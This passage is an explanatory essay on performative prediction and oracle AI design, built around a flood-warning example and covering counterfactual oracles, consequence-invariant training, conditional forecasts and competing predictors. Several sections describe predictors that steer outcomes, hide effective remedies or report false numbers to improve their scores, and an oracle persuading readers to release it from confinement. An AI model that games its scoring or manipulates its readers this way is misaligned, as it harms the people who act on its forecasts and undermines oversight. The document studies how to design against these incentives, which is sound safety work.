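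Finnveden's distinction seems to be the important one, and it fits what Krueger and colleagues found. But John_Maxwell later accepted that a machine could arrive at self-fulfilling forecasts without knowing anything about itself. If it believes that some other forecaster is always right, and revises its picture of the future until all the parts are consistent, it will tend to settle on a future in which that forecaster says something that then comes true. Asking the machine repeatedly could have a similar effect if each time it takes into account how people reacted to its last answer.

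All these training methods lead to stable forecasts, but the town with a threshold of 0.5 has none. An oracle that kept revising its forecast for that town would never finish, and the forecast it published would depend on when it ran out of time.

### Training without a stake in the outcome

Developers could try to remove every reward for influence from training. This is the aim of Scientist AI, a design for a system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed it as an alternative to AI agents. *The Case for Scientist AI*, by LawZero, the Montréal nonprofit developing the system, uses a football example to explain the danger of rewarding influence. A Brazil player who wants to predict the team's World Cup results accurately can predict a defeat and then throw the game.

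*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a solution called consequence-invariant training. Developers train the predictor on a fixed set of records to give the probabilities that ideal Bayesian reasoning would draw from them. No part of the training may reward or penalise the predictor for the effects of its answers once people see them. This rule covers effects that developers expect or hope for, as well as those they observe. It also applies when developers choose between saved versions of the predictor, so they could not keep the flood models with the best track records after publication.

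Effects of published forecasts can still enter the data for a later training run as ordinary observations. This need not bring back the yearly cycle between 0.8 and 0.1, because the design also requires the predictor to learn what would happen if the system published a given number. It can learn this response function from records such as "published 0.8, levee reinforced, no flood" and "published 0.1, levee left alone, flood". The naive model cycled because it had only the flood rates.

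The formal definition of consequence-invariance uses symmetry. In one example, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the chance of moving up equals the published forecast when that forecast is between 1/4 and 3/4. Every forecast in that range is accurate, so a predictor could steer the number almost anywhere while staying accurate. Consequence-invariance requires the predictor's forecasts at 7 and at −7 to be mirror images of each other. The predictor therefore cannot steer the number toward 10 from both sides, because it would have to steer equally toward −10. Bengio and colleagues point out that it could still steer the number toward zero, which is its own mirror image.

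They also prove an upper limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. The limit is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones with similar losses, multiplied by the largest factor by which training could increase that share. They give reasons to expect both numbers to be small, but nobody can compute either directly in practice. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and says it covers hidden goals in the predictor but not misuse or honest mistakes.

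### Why disinterest doesn't produce a stable number

Suppose all of this works perfectly, so that the predictor has no preference about whether the town floods and correctly predicts what would follow from any given forecast. A separate piece of software, the scaffold, still has to choose which number to give the town, and this is where the difficulty arises. Bengio and colleagues want that number to equal the predictor's estimate of the risk once the number has been released, which is the condition *r*(*p*) = *p*. They note that several numbers may satisfy this condition, or none.

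If several forecasts satisfy the condition, the scaffold chooses between them by explicit rules that people can audit, such as taking the one with the lowest predicted harm. If none does, it can release a number that comes as close as possible to satisfying it. For the town with a threshold of 0.5, that number is just under 0.50, so the town gets no warning and will probably flood. Boeken and colleagues' rule of scoring only the error gave the same result.

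The design also includes a guardrail, which withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the risk of a specified harm by too much compared with saying nothing. This doesn't help if the town treats silence as no news, because its risk is then 0.8 both without a forecast and after a forecast of 0.49. The forecast doesn't raise the risk, so the guardrail lets it through.

Designers could instead write a rule that selects whichever number leads to the lower flood risk when published, and the scaffold would then release 0.50. That would protect the town, but the forecast would be five times the true risk. Consequence-invariant training removes the predictor's incentive to choose a false number for its own benefit. Someone still has to choose a false number, or decide to publish something other than a single number.

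### What today's forecasting models learn from

In 2025 and 2026, developers mostly trained and tested forecasting language models on questions whose answers the models could not affect. A typical training question is about an event that has already happened. The model sees only information from before the event, gives a probability, and receives a reward based on a measure such as the Brier loss. Some tests use future events so that the model cannot have seen the answer, but hardly anyone reads these test forecasts, so they are unlikely to change an election or a flood.

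Under these conditions a proper scoring rule works as intended, and steering the outcome doesn't improve the score. If conditions changed, the reward itself would do little to prevent steering. Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training strengthens those that score well, is more like Armstrong's second and third oracles than his first. If developers used it on forecasts that people had read and acted on, it would strengthen whatever numbers scored best after people responded, including those just below a threshold.

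There is very little direct evidence on this question. Few experiments have studied a language model whose own forecast changes the event it is scored on, and the clearest demonstrations of learned steering are still small simulations like those of Krueger and colleagues. Hospital alerts and school dropout scores do affect real outcomes, but they come from simpler models, and researchers have mainly studied what happened to the patients and pupils. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) cites one finding that such systems produce more false positives if people rely too heavily on their predictions and the systems are then retrained on the results.

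Training on old questions is also a problem because other people's warnings may have influenced the answers. Krueger and colleagues cite a 2015 study in which a model predicted a lower risk for pneumonia patients with asthma than for other pneumonia patients. The patients with asthma had done better because doctors treated them more aggressively, so a hospital that gave them less care because of the model would have put them in danger. Similarly, a flood model trained on towns where a hydrologist had always warned people in time would put the risk at 0.1. A town that replaced its hydrologist with this model would leave its levee alone and face a risk of 0.8.

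## Does it help to ask what would happen if nobody heard the forecast?

The hydrologist's forecast of 0.8 is exactly right for a spring in which nobody hears it. If developers scored an oracle on its accuracy for that spring, instead of the one in which the town reacts, a successful warning would no longer lower the oracle's score.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, designed a counterfactual oracle that earns its reward this way. Every question goes through the same steps:

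1. Someone asks about something that an automatic system can check later, such as whether the town floods this spring. The oracle records an answer.
2. A random draw, which the oracle cannot predict, decides whether to erase the answer. The chance of erasure is small, say one in ten.
3. After an erasure, no person ever sees the answer. The automatic system keeps a copy, waits for the spring to end and scores it.
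4. Without an erasure, the operators switch the oracle off with a reward of zero, and only then read the answer.

The reward is *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*), where *I* is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, and *S* is a proper scoring rule that compares the outcome *F* with the answer *o*. The best answer is the expected value of *F* given an erasure. For the flood, with the Brier loss and a probability ε of erasure, the expected loss is

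ε[(*p* − 0.8)² + 0.8 × 0.2].

The town never sees an erased forecast, so nothing the oracle writes can change the 0.8 in this formula. The best report is therefore 0.8 for any town threshold and any ε above zero. A proper scoring rule works if the forecast cannot affect the outcome, and that is now true in every scored spring.

In the town with a threshold of 0.6, the oracle that minimised its ordinary Brier loss published about 0.59, so the town didn't reinforce the levee. The counterfactual oracle publishes 0.8, and the town reinforces it. If the town sets its threshold by comparing costs, with $100 million of damage at risk, the counterfactual oracle's forecast leads it to pay for the work whenever the work is worth doing, which is up to a cost of $70 million. With the ordinary oracle, the town would pay only up to $43.75 million.

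Armstrong and O'Rourke were mainly worried about manipulation. They assumed that, in the worst case, at least one possible answer would persuade its readers to let the oracle out of its confinement. Operators could remove any motive for writing that answer by always switching the oracle off before reading, but then it would have no reason to write anything useful. Occasional erasures give it a reason to be accurate, and it still gains nothing by persuading its readers because its reward is settled before they start to read.

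The idea goes back at least to a comment on *A taxonomy of Oracle AIs* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a post on the forum LessWrong. The commenter proposed a predictor that would occasionally, at random, print "no predictions today, run me again tomorrow". All its other predictions would describe what happens after that message. The difficulty is that the town may ask again the next day, hear 0.8 and reinforce the levee, in which case the risk after a day of silence is only 0.1. The commenter meant to ask only about events due before the next run, such as the next day's share prices, but that would rule out most disaster warnings, which have to come early enough for people to act.

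### What the oracle learns from

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When a forecast was erased before anyone read it, the profits were 25 for the first company, 24 for the second, and so on down to 0. When a forecast was published, a company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned only from the erased cases, and its error fell to zero on those but not on published forecasts.

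The trained network forecasts 6 for a company that would have earned 6 if nobody heard the forecast. Investors and customers read the forecast, and the company earns 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. More training can't remove this error, because the network is trained to predict what happens when nobody hears the forecast, and 6 is already correct for that case. A published forecast of 10.5 would come true, and a model retrained on published forecasts would move towards it. That model would be perfectly accurate, but 4.5 of the 10.5 would come from its own influence. Armstrong and O'Rourke accept the error on published forecasts to avoid rewarding that influence.

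Armstrong's 2019 simulation included a counterfactual oracle as well as the three designs that learned from published answers. In a random tenth of rounds, the program replaced the oracle's number with zero. The oracle published the average outcome from those rounds alone, which soon settled near 1. The "deluded" oracle averaged the outcomes from all rounds in the same way and ended up at 4 or −5. The counterfactual oracle also had no incentive to give the cheating answer of 2.5, because nobody would receive it in a round that counted. However, on Armstrong's response curve, publishing 1 leads to an average outcome of 2, so this oracle's published answers were also wrong.

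Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, points out that this is close to ordinary machine learning, with "erased" meaning "selected for training". The system keeps learning while people use it, and the draw comes after it has answered, so it cannot prepare one kind of answer for training and another for use. Dai quotes Paul Christiano's argument that a learner which behaves well on the training cases must then behave well on the others. The oracle does give the same answer, 0.8, in both kinds of spring, but that answer is accurate only when the town doesn't hear it, because the town floods far less often when it does.

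Random selection also fixes a problem that context swapping could not. Developers who kept the flood models with the best records kept those that published 0.59 and gave no warning. If only erased forecasts count toward a model's record, every town in the comparison has a risk of 0.8, so the models that forecast 0.8 have the best records.

Dai thinks it is misleading to call the design "safe and useful", as Armstrong and O'Rourke do. For instance, training could produce a system that pursues something other than a good score on the current question, or a hostile group could gain control of the data used for scoring. Dai first wrote that a simple, isolated scoring system would rule out cheating, but changed position after Alex Turner objected that the outcome being scored is still a physical event that a capable enough system might try to alter. Christiano replied that gradient descent would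 not favour such behaviour. Erasure removes one reward for manipulation, but whether the system would manipulate for other reasons depends on what training produces.

### The price of an erased warning

Suppose a hundred towns each have a 0.8 chance of flooding if they don't act on a warning, and the draw erases one forecast in ten. Ninety towns hear the warning and reinforce their levees, and about nine of them flood. The other ten hear nothing, and about eight of them flood. A warning would have reduced those eight to about one, so the total is about 17 floods instead of the 10 expected if every town had been warned.

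If a flood does $100 million of damage, the seven extra floods cost $700 million. The ten towns that heard nothing each save $43.75 million on levee work if their threshold is 0.5. The net loss is $262.5 million, or about $2.6 million for each of the hundred towns. Commenters on *Contest*, a 2019 post in which Armstrong offered $1,000 for good questions to put to an oracle, discussed "erasure insurance" that would compensate the unlucky. A hundred towns could run such a fund, but it couldn't compensate people who drown.

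Operators could erase fewer warnings. This has no drawback if the oracle can already predict the river and only needs an incentive to report its prediction, as in Armstrong and O'Rourke's mathematical model. But if the system has to learn from the erased cases, each scored answer about a threatened town means 0.7 extra floods on average, whatever the erasure rate. Estimating the risk of flooding when no warning is heard, with a standard error of five percentage points, takes 64 such answers and about 45 extra floods. Erasing one warning in a hundred instead of one in ten would spread those floods over ten times as many springs, but learning would also take ten times as long.

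A gentler way to collect silent cases is to introduce warnings gradually. Kaiser Permanente did this with its hospital alerts, so no doctor lost a warning they were used to getting. Records from before a town had any forecasts could also help, if the river hasn't changed much since.

None of this works well for the worst disasters. If one warning in ten were erased, a town that faces a serious flood threat once a century would provide one scored warning every thousand years. A pandemic or a nuclear war threatens everybody at once, so there are no other towns to learn from. Few people would agree to suppress a true warning of either just to train the oracle. If the disaster also destroyed the automatic scoring system, the oracle's record would contain only cases in which the disaster did not happen, and an oracle trained on that record would learn to report a risk of zero.

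Always reading the frightening forecasts would ruin the oracle's incentive to be accurate, though operators would be tempted to do it. Suppose they never erase a forecast of 0.7 or more, so that such forecasts are never scored and earn zero. If the reward is minus the Brier loss, zero is the best possible reward, and the oracle can guarantee it by forecasting at least 0.7 for every town, even those on hills. If the reward is 1 minus the Brier loss, zero is the worst possible reward, so the oracle stays just under 0.7 even when the true figure is 0.8. Operators can safely exempt certain questions in advance, such as any about large cities, because the oracle can't change which question it received. But they then have to trust that an oracle rewarded for accuracy about small towns will also be accurate about cities.

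### Erasing the answer only in the model

Holtman avoids the extra floods by having the erasure happen only in the oracle's planning. Before it answers, the oracle copies its model of the world, built from everything it has observed, and alters the copy so that people always see a blank screen. It works out which answer would best predict the future of that imaginary world, then displays the answer on the real screen. In the flood example the answer is again 0.8, and the town always gets to read it.

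The blank screen never appears in reality, so the oracle has no direct evidence of what follows it. Holtman suggests using the times when people asked about something else. If the town once asked only about the wheat harvest, the answer contained nothing about the river, so what happened next shows how the town behaves without a flood forecast.

Those springs may be a poor guide, though, because people ask about the river when the snow is deep and the water is rising, and about wheat otherwise. If the town has asked about the river in every dangerous spring, its records contain no dangerous spring without a flood forecast, and the oracle has to extrapolate from safe ones. It might do this well if it understands rivers and levees, but nobody can check, because the screen is never actually left blank. Random erasure provides this check, but it sometimes withholds a warning the town needs. A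 sensible compromise might be to use Holtman's design for most questions and real erasures for a few, in places where a missed warning would do little damage.

Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, describes a related design that needs no reward function. A predictor receives the record of past forecasts and outcomes, where a special message marks each erasure. It then predicts what comes next as though that message had just appeared. Armstrong suggests also asking for the prediction without the message, since the difference shows how far the answer itself would move the outcome. For the uncertain council, the two numbers are 0.80 and 0.47. For the town with a threshold of 0.5, there is no second number because no published forecast stays true.

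### What people hear instead

A counterfactual forecast depends on what people do when they hear nothing, and they may not do nothing. Suppose the town buys a second counterfactual oracle as a backup and consults it only when the first one's answer is erased. Each has a one-in-ten chance of erasure. The second oracle reports 0.8, since it is scored only when the town has heard neither of them. The town therefore hears 0.8 after nine in ten of the first oracle's erasures, and the average risk after such an erasure is

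0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.17.

So the first oracle reports 0.17. In nine springs out of ten, the town reads this, sees no reason to reinforce the levee, and faces a risk of 0.8. Its overall risk is about 0.74, compared with 0.17 without the backup.

Armstrong and O'Rourke saw this problem and ruled out putting the same question to a second oracle after an erasure. A commenter on *Oracle paper*, the forum post announcing their design, asked why the oracle couldn't assume that people would ignore all its future answers too. The reply was that if each erasure has probability ε, a run of *n* erasures has probability ε*ⁿ* and would probably leave the user very frustrated, so the oracle's answers would all describe a strange and rare situation. With an erasure rate of one in ten, three in a row happen one time in a thousand. According to the reply, making erasures rarer was better than letting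 people ask again. In the discussion of *Contest*, one commenter proposed a stricter rule for oracles that forecast a fixed number of days ahead, under which nobody would use any such oracle for that many days after an erasure.

A rule about oracles doesn't cover other people who give warnings. If a hydrologist would have alerted the town anyway, a counterfactual oracle correctly reports a risk of 0.1, and a council that trusts the oracle more than the hydrologist may stay at home. For the same reason, a counterfactual oracle asked about Covid-19 in March 2020 would have given a lower figure than the 510,000 deaths in Report 9.

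A town that gets a forecast every year will notice when one is missing, and may take the silence itself as a warning. If it reinforces its levee with probability *s* when it hears nothing, the risk after an erasure is 0.8 − 0.7*s*, and the oracle reports that number. Once *s* is above 3/7, the report falls below the town's threshold of 0.5, and the town ignores it. If the town always reinforces after silence, the oracle reports 0.1 whenever it is heard, so the town leaves the levee as it is and the risk is 0.8.

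The town could promise to leave the levee alone after an erasure. In Armstrong's post, users must similarly commit in advance to what they will do if they don't see the answer. That promise is hard to keep. Erasures are random, so an erasure gives no information about the river, but a council that consults the oracle only in dangerous springs already has good reason to worry. Replacing the erased forecast with a harmless standard message doesn't fully solve the problem either, because people react to the message. In Armstrong's simulation the standard message was the number zero, which led to an average outcome of 1. If it had been −2, the average outcome would have been −2, and the oracle would have learned to report −2.

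The more people rely on forecasts, the less a world where nobody hears them resembles normal life. One commenter on Muehlhauser's post imagined governments and businesses so dependent on predictors that every question got the same answer, that the economy would crash without the predictor. Similarly, a town that has dismissed its hydrologist because the oracle is so good may be in far more danger in a spring without a forecast than it ever was before it relied on the oracle.

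### Does the answer describe the wrong world?

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects to the question itself, even if people who hear no forecast behave exactly as the designers intend. Researchers working on Scientist AI had suggested asking how likely an event is if the answer is deleted or has no effect on the world. Heitzig replies that someone who has read the answer knows this premise is false, and that it was false from the start because they asked in order to read the answer. If the outcome depends on what they come to believe, the answer "describes the wrong world". Armstrong's *Contest* had already conceded that the answer might not mean anything real to its readers.

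The council deciding about the levee should ask what would happen if nobody heard the forecast. Anyone deciding whether to prevent something needs to know what will happen if they do nothing, and that premise becomes false as soon as they act. The figure of 0.8 gives the town its reason to reinforce the levee, and that reason is just as good after the work has made the figure out of date.

But the town can't work out from the 0.8 alone how safe it will be after the levee work. So far it could calculate the remaining risk of 0.1 because it knew from its engineers that the work removes seven eighths of the risk. Without that knowledge, it couldn't tell whether the work would lower the risk to 0.1 or only to 0.75. With $100 million at stake, the work would save $70 million in expected damage in the first case and $5 million in the second, so it would be worth its $43.75 million cost only in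 the first.

Heitzig's objection is stronger for people who are affected by the outcome but don't control it. A regional official preparing shelters for a hundred warned towns should plan for about 10 floods, and would badly overprepare by planning for 80. An investor who reads that a company will earn 6 and then sees it earn 7.8 was correctly told what the company would have earned if nobody had heard the forecast. But these readers need to know what will happen now that the forecast is public. Heitzig proposes to ask that and to accept a set of probabilities as the answer, because several different numbers might each come true if published, and the oracle would otherwise have to choose between them.

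If the town instead promised to reinforce its levee after every erasure, the counterfactual oracle's best answer would be the missing 0.1. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if someone gives the treatment after an erasure, so that there is a result to score. To decide whether the levee work is worth its cost, the council needs both numbers, each clearly labeled with what the town does in that case.

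## Does it help to ask for one forecast for each possible response?

The hydrologist can replace her single number with a conditional forecast: "0.8 if you leave the levee alone, 0.1 if you reinforce it." Her forecast may change what the town chooses, but not the risk that follows from either choice, so it stays true whatever the town does.

The council also learns from the pair that the work would reduce expected damage by $70 million. When the work costs $43.75 million, no single number can stay true, but the pair is true and still leads the council to reinforce the levee.

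Conditional forecasts also solve the retraining problem. The flood model that was refitted to last spring's flood rate swung between 0.8 and 0.1. A model that keeps separate records for reinforced and unreinforced levees estimates 0.1 for the first and 0.8 for the second, and refitting it in later springs doesn't change either estimate. Boeken and colleagues prove a general version of this, provided that every action always has some chance of being taken, so that no record stays empty.

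### When does the pair stay true?

In Boeken and colleagues' Covid-19 example, no single forecast of infections was correct. They then let policymakers see two forecasts, one with social distancing and one without, and choose the policy with the lower forecast. It is now correct to forecast that many infections are certain without distancing and impossible with it. Policymakers respond by imposing distancing, and few infections follow.

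This works because the forecast affects infections only through the policy. Boeken and colleagues prove a general version of this for causal diagrams, in which arrows show what influences what. If we know only the diagram, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist exactly when the variable we condition on blocks every path from the forecast to the outcome. If a path remains open, they can construct a case that fits the diagram and has no correct forecast.

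Panic is one such path. Suppose that any published figure of 0.8 or more frightens the levee's maintenance crew into leaving town. Without the crew, the flood risk is 0.9 with the old levee and 0.3 with the reinforced one. If the hydrologist publishes her pair of 0.8 and 0.1, it will be false whatever the council does. She can allow for the panic by publishing 0.9 and 0.3 instead, which will be true because the 0.9 will also make the crew leave.

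Complacency can cause a worse problem. Suppose the crew patrols a reinforced levee only if its published risk is at least 0.2, and that the risk is 0.1 with patrols and 0.3 without them. If the hydrologist publishes a number below 0.2, the crew doesn't patrol and the risk is 0.3. If she publishes 0.2 or higher, the crew patrols and the risk is 0.1. No published number for the reinforced levee can be accurate, so this half of the forecast has the same problem as the original single forecast.

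She could fix this by conditioning on the crew as well as the levee, which takes four numbers instead of two. Boeken and colleagues' theorem allows for this, since several channels can count as one combined condition. But ten separate yes-or-no reactions would need 1,024 numbers, and the hydrologist would have to know about all ten reactions.

A pair of forecasts can also fail when a hidden cause affects both the action and the outcome. Suppose half of all levees have cracks that only the local council knows about. Once reinforced, a cracked levee has a flood risk of 0.15 and a sound one 0.05. After a mild forecast, only the councils with cracked levees reinforce them, so the risk among reinforced towns is 0.15. After an alarming forecast, every council reinforces its levee, and the risk is 0.10. The correct forecast for "if you reinforce" therefore depends again on which forecast was issued,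 even though the forecast affects floods only through the levee.

### The remedy that nobody tries

An oracle may have no reason to publish a pair of accurate forecasts, even if one exists. The town can respond in only one way each spring, so only one of the two forecasts can be checked against what happens.

Suppose a town's flood risk is 0.95 if nobody acts and 0.40 if the town reinforces its levee. The work costs $20 million and prevents $55 million of expected damage, so the town does it if the oracle reports both risks honestly. The oracle's expected Brier loss is then 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24. If the town does nothing, an accurate forecast has an expected loss of only 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. The oracle can therefore lower its expected loss by reporting 0.95 for both responses, which makes the work look useless. The town then leaves the levee as it is, and its flood risk stays at 0.95.

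The false number is never tested, because no town that receives this forecast reinforces its levee. If a hundred such towns receive the forecast, about 95 flood, as the oracle said they would if they did nothing, so the oracle's record is perfectly calibrated. About 55 of those floods would not have happened if the towns had heard the truth, but nothing in the record shows this.

In Hudson's intensive care unit example, extra care cuts the risk of death from 90% to 20%. When the unit asks for the risk both with and without extra care, the oracle does best by reporting 90% without it and a higher number with it. Doctors then withhold care that would have saved most of these patients.

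| Case | Risk without action | Risk with action | Loss without action | Loss with action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original flood town | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| intensive care | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| hidden remedy | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.0475 | 0.24 |

The difference between the two losses is

*a*(1 − *a*) − *b*(1 − *b*) = (*a* − *b*)(1 − *a* − *b*),

so the oracle gains by hiding a remedy whenever *a* + *b* is more than 1. That means it hides remedies for disasters that are nearly certain without action and still quite possible with it, which are bad cases to get wrong.

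In the original flood town the sum is 0.9, so the oracle's expected score is higher if the town reinforces the levee. This does no harm if the work is worth doing, but the incentive is the same whatever the work costs. Suppose it costs $80 million but saves only $70 million. If the oracle reports 0.95 instead of 0.8 for the old levee, the work appears to save $85 million. The town then pays for it, and nobody can check the forecast for the old levee.

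Boeken and colleagues name two kinds of accuracy. A conditional forecast is observationally correct if its numbers are right for every action that might happen, and counterfactually correct if they are right for the actions that won't. In their example, a forecaster finds traffic on Route A hard to predict, so she forecasts a terrible jam there. Every driver then takes Route B, and she scores well on her forecast for that route.

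### Two impossibility results

In 2010 the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule can prevent this if there is one expert and the decision maker always takes the action that looks best. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, regardless of whether a flood is worse than a dry spring.

Hudson retells their example, in which one action succeeds half the time and another a quarter of the time. If the expert reports both rates honestly, the decision maker chooses the better action, and the expert's expected logarithmic loss is about 0.69. If the expert instead says that the better action succeeds only 20% of the time, the decision maker chooses the other one, and the expert's expected loss falls to about 0.56.

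In these cases the number for the action people take is at least true. Boeken and colleagues prove that this can fail too. Suppose the council in the original flood town distrusts levees and will pay for the work only if the forecast for the reinforced levee is 0.05 or less. An honest forecast of 0.8 and 0.1 leads to no work and an expected loss of 0.16. If the oracle reports 0.05 instead of 0.1, the council reinforces the levee, and the expected loss is (0.05 − 0.1)² + 0.09 = 0.0925. The oracle gets a better score with a number that is false for the very action the town takes. (The town is also better off, though only because its rule was a bad one.)

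*Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction* (Boeken, 2026) proves that for essentially any ordinary scoring rule, some way of responding to forecasts rewards a false report like this one. The rule only has to make some events easier to predict than others. The theorem still holds when people choose partly at random, as long as the score stays the same.

Researchers have found several ways around these results, each of which changes something the theorems hold fixed. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) treats these methods as interchangeable parts of a design, since all are meant to score advice in a way the advice can't distort.

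### Deciding at random

A decision maker can test the forecast for a response they would normally reject by sometimes choosing that response. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues worked out how to score forecasts when the decision maker is willing to do this. They divide the score by the probability of the response that was chosen, so the score counts for more when that response was unlikely.

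Suppose the hidden-remedy town follows the forecast 99% of the time and does the opposite 1% of the time. If the forecast is honest, the town reinforces its levee with probability 0.99, and the oracle's expected loss is

0.99 × (0.24 / 0.99) + 0.01 × (0.0475 / 0.01) = 0.2875.

The probabilities cancel, so the oracle's loss is the sum of the losses for both numbers, as though the town had tried both actions. The oracle no longer gains anything by steering the town. If it reports 0.95 for the reinforced levee, the loss for that number rises from 0.24 to 0.5425, and the total rises to 0.59.

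This method requires the town to leave its levee alone in one spring out of a hundred, knowing that it will almost certainly flood. Chen and colleagues prove that the decision maker must give every available action some chance of being chosen. If an action has no chance, two experts who disagree only about that action get the same score, so the score can't reward the one who is right. Making the bad action rarer requires larger scores. With a 1% chance, even an honest oracle can lose 90 in a single spring if the town leaves the levee alone and happens to stay dry. With a 0.1% chance, it can lose 900. If a decision maker pays experts according to these scores, the largest possible payment grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

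Hudson adds that people often can't commit to a terrible action, and may not know the exact probabilities with which they choose. For an AI system, very small probabilities would also require a huge amount of training data. Random erasure also led to some floods, but it tested only what happens when the town hears nothing, while random decisions test both forecasts.

Chen and colleagues were designing decision markets, an idea of the economist Robin Hanson. Traders bet on what would follow from each possible action, and the organiser cancels bets on actions that nobody takes. In their example, a manager wants to hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The market gives developer A a 60% chance and developer B an 80% chance. A trader who knows that the true figures are 70% and 80% can profit only by correcting the figure for A, and only if the manager hires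 A. So the trader pushes B's figure below 70%, and the manager hires A, the worse developer.

In *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2023) propose scoring forecasts against a proxy so that the decision maker doesn't need to choose at random. A town would then need another measurement that is a good guide to how the levee would perform and doesn't depend on what the council decides.

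### Giving the oracle a stake

An expert whose pay depends on how things turn out has no reason to hide a good remedy. Chen, Kash and Ruberry studied the case where a single expert recommends an action instead of forecasting the result of each one. *Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, asks what else such an expert can be led to reveal, and proposes giving or selling the expert shares in the decision maker's project.

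Suppose the oracle's reward falls by one point for every million dollars the town loses to a flood or spends on the work. In the hidden-remedy town, doing nothing has an expected cost of $95 million. Reinforcing the levee costs $20 million and leaves $40 million of expected damage, for a total of $60 million. The oracle therefore has an incentive to get the town to do the work. It also no longer has an incentive to promote the $80 million levee in the original flood town, where doing nothing costs $80 million and reinforcing costs $90 million.

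Besides a recommendation, the shares can reveal how well the expert expects the project to go. If the decision maker offers more and more shares at rising prices, the expert buys until the next share costs more than it is worth. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that nothing else about the outcome can be extracted without making the recommendation unreliable. If the only possible outcomes are a flood and a dry spring, the town can work out the probability of a flood from the expected damage. If floods can be minor or major, the town still learns the expected damage but can't rely on the oracle for the chance of a major flood.

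In the hidden-remedy town, an oracle rewarded only for results can report 0.95 and 0.01, since those forecasts lead the town to reinforce the levee just as truthful ones would. Boeken and colleagues partly solve this by adding a bonus for accuracy, small enough that the oracle can never gain by causing a worse decision. The right decision here is worth $35 million more than the wrong one, so a bonus worth less than that makes the oracle report 0.40 truthfully without giving it a reason to steer the decision. But someone has to know in advance how much more the right decision is worth, and the forecast for the old levee still goes untested.

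A bigger drawback is that the designer must put a value on every possible outcome. That may be feasible for a levee with an agreed price, but it is much harder for a pandemic. Hudson points out that some outcomes could change what people want or their ability to report it. The oracle is also no longer indifferent to what happens, because it has a stake in the result.

### Scoring only the error

Boeken and colleagues' divergence score, which counts only the error in a forecast, also works for conditional forecasts. It removes the oracle's incentive to favor the more predictable action. For the council that wanted a figure of 0.05, an honest forecast has an error of zero under this score, and the false one has an error of 0.0025.

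The score needs at least two outcomes for each action that people take. If *n* towns take an action and a share *s* of them flood, the estimated error of a forecast *f* is

(*s* − *f*)² − *s*(1 − *s*)/(*n* − 1).

The second term corrects for luck. Suppose ten towns reinforce their levees after a forecast of 0.40, and five of them flood. The squared gap between 0.40 and the observed rate of 0.50 is 0.01, and the second term is 0.028, so the estimate is about −0.018. A single estimate can be negative, but for a true forecast the estimates average zero.

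Separate forecasts solve only half of the hidden remedy problem. An honest oracle has an expected error of zero, but so does an oracle that reports 0.95 for both actions, because the town then does nothing and 0.95 is the true probability for doing nothing. The oracle no longer has a reason to hide the remedy, but it has no reason to reveal it either. If some towns act against the advice, their outcomes expose the false forecast and increase the oracle's expected error. Unlike Chen and colleagues' method, this doesn't require anyone to know how likely each action was, but some towns still have to take the worse one.

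### Two predictors in competition

Hudson's solution is to ask two predictors and score each on its own accuracy minus the other's, so whatever one gains the other loses. If the town does something that makes floods easier to predict, both become more accurate by the same amount and their scores don't change, so neither can gain by steering the town toward predictable outcomes.

Suppose both predictors report 0.95 for both actions in the hidden-remedy town. The town does nothing, and each predictor scores zero. Now one of them switches to the true figure of 0.40 for the reinforced levee. If the town uses the more favourable of the two forecasts for each action, it reinforces the levee. The honest predictor's expected loss is 0.24 and its rival's is 0.5425, so the honest one gains 0.3025 by correcting a false report that would have been safe for a single oracle.

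Exaggerated promises fail for the same reason. If one predictor claims that a useless remedy would lower the risk from 0.8 to 0.1, the town tries it, and a rival who forecast 0.8 scores better by 0.49 on average.

Hudson proves that if all the predictors know the true probabilities, honesty is an equilibrium, meaning no predictor can gain by changing only its own report. Other equilibria may exist, but in all of them the decision maker takes the best action and the forecasts for that action are true. The town doesn't have to choose at random, and nobody has to put a value on a flood. A second theorem shows that among symmetric rules, only this kind of competition can achieve these results, so developers are unlikely to get them by accident.

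The town also doesn't have to be so trusting of good news. With two predictors, it can average their forecasts, because if one reports falsely, the other can exaggerate enough to outweigh the false report and still come out ahead. Averaging can fail with three predictors. Suppose the levee costs $40 million and two predictors report 0.95 for both actions. Even if the third says that the levee would remove all risk and that doing nothing makes a flood certain, the averages imply a saving of only about $33 million, so the town does nothing. In an earlier version of the paper, Hudson proves that averaging works for any number of predictors if groups of them can change their reports together, since two could then expose the third and share the gain.

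Forecasts for actions that nobody takes are still less reliable, because the predictors have only a limited reason to get them right, though no reason to distort them. A decision maker could insist on trying whichever action the predictors disagree about, which would give them a reason to be honest about every action. But if the predictors differ by even a tiny error, that rule picks actions without regard to what the decision maker wants. Choosing at random among the actions that look acceptable is safer. It gives the predictors a reason to be honest about all the acceptable actions and, unlike Chen and colleagues' method, never requires taking a disastrous action.

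"Reinforce the levee" is also a vague action. Hudson gives the example of a diner who asks only which restaurant to visit. The predictor can still influence which dish the diner orders, so the same problem remains on a smaller scale. Describing actions in more detail solves this, and Hudson shows that it needn't take long. The town can split its options in half, ask how it would fare if it then chose from each half, discard the worse half, and repeat. Choosing among a thousand levee designs would take about ten comparisons.

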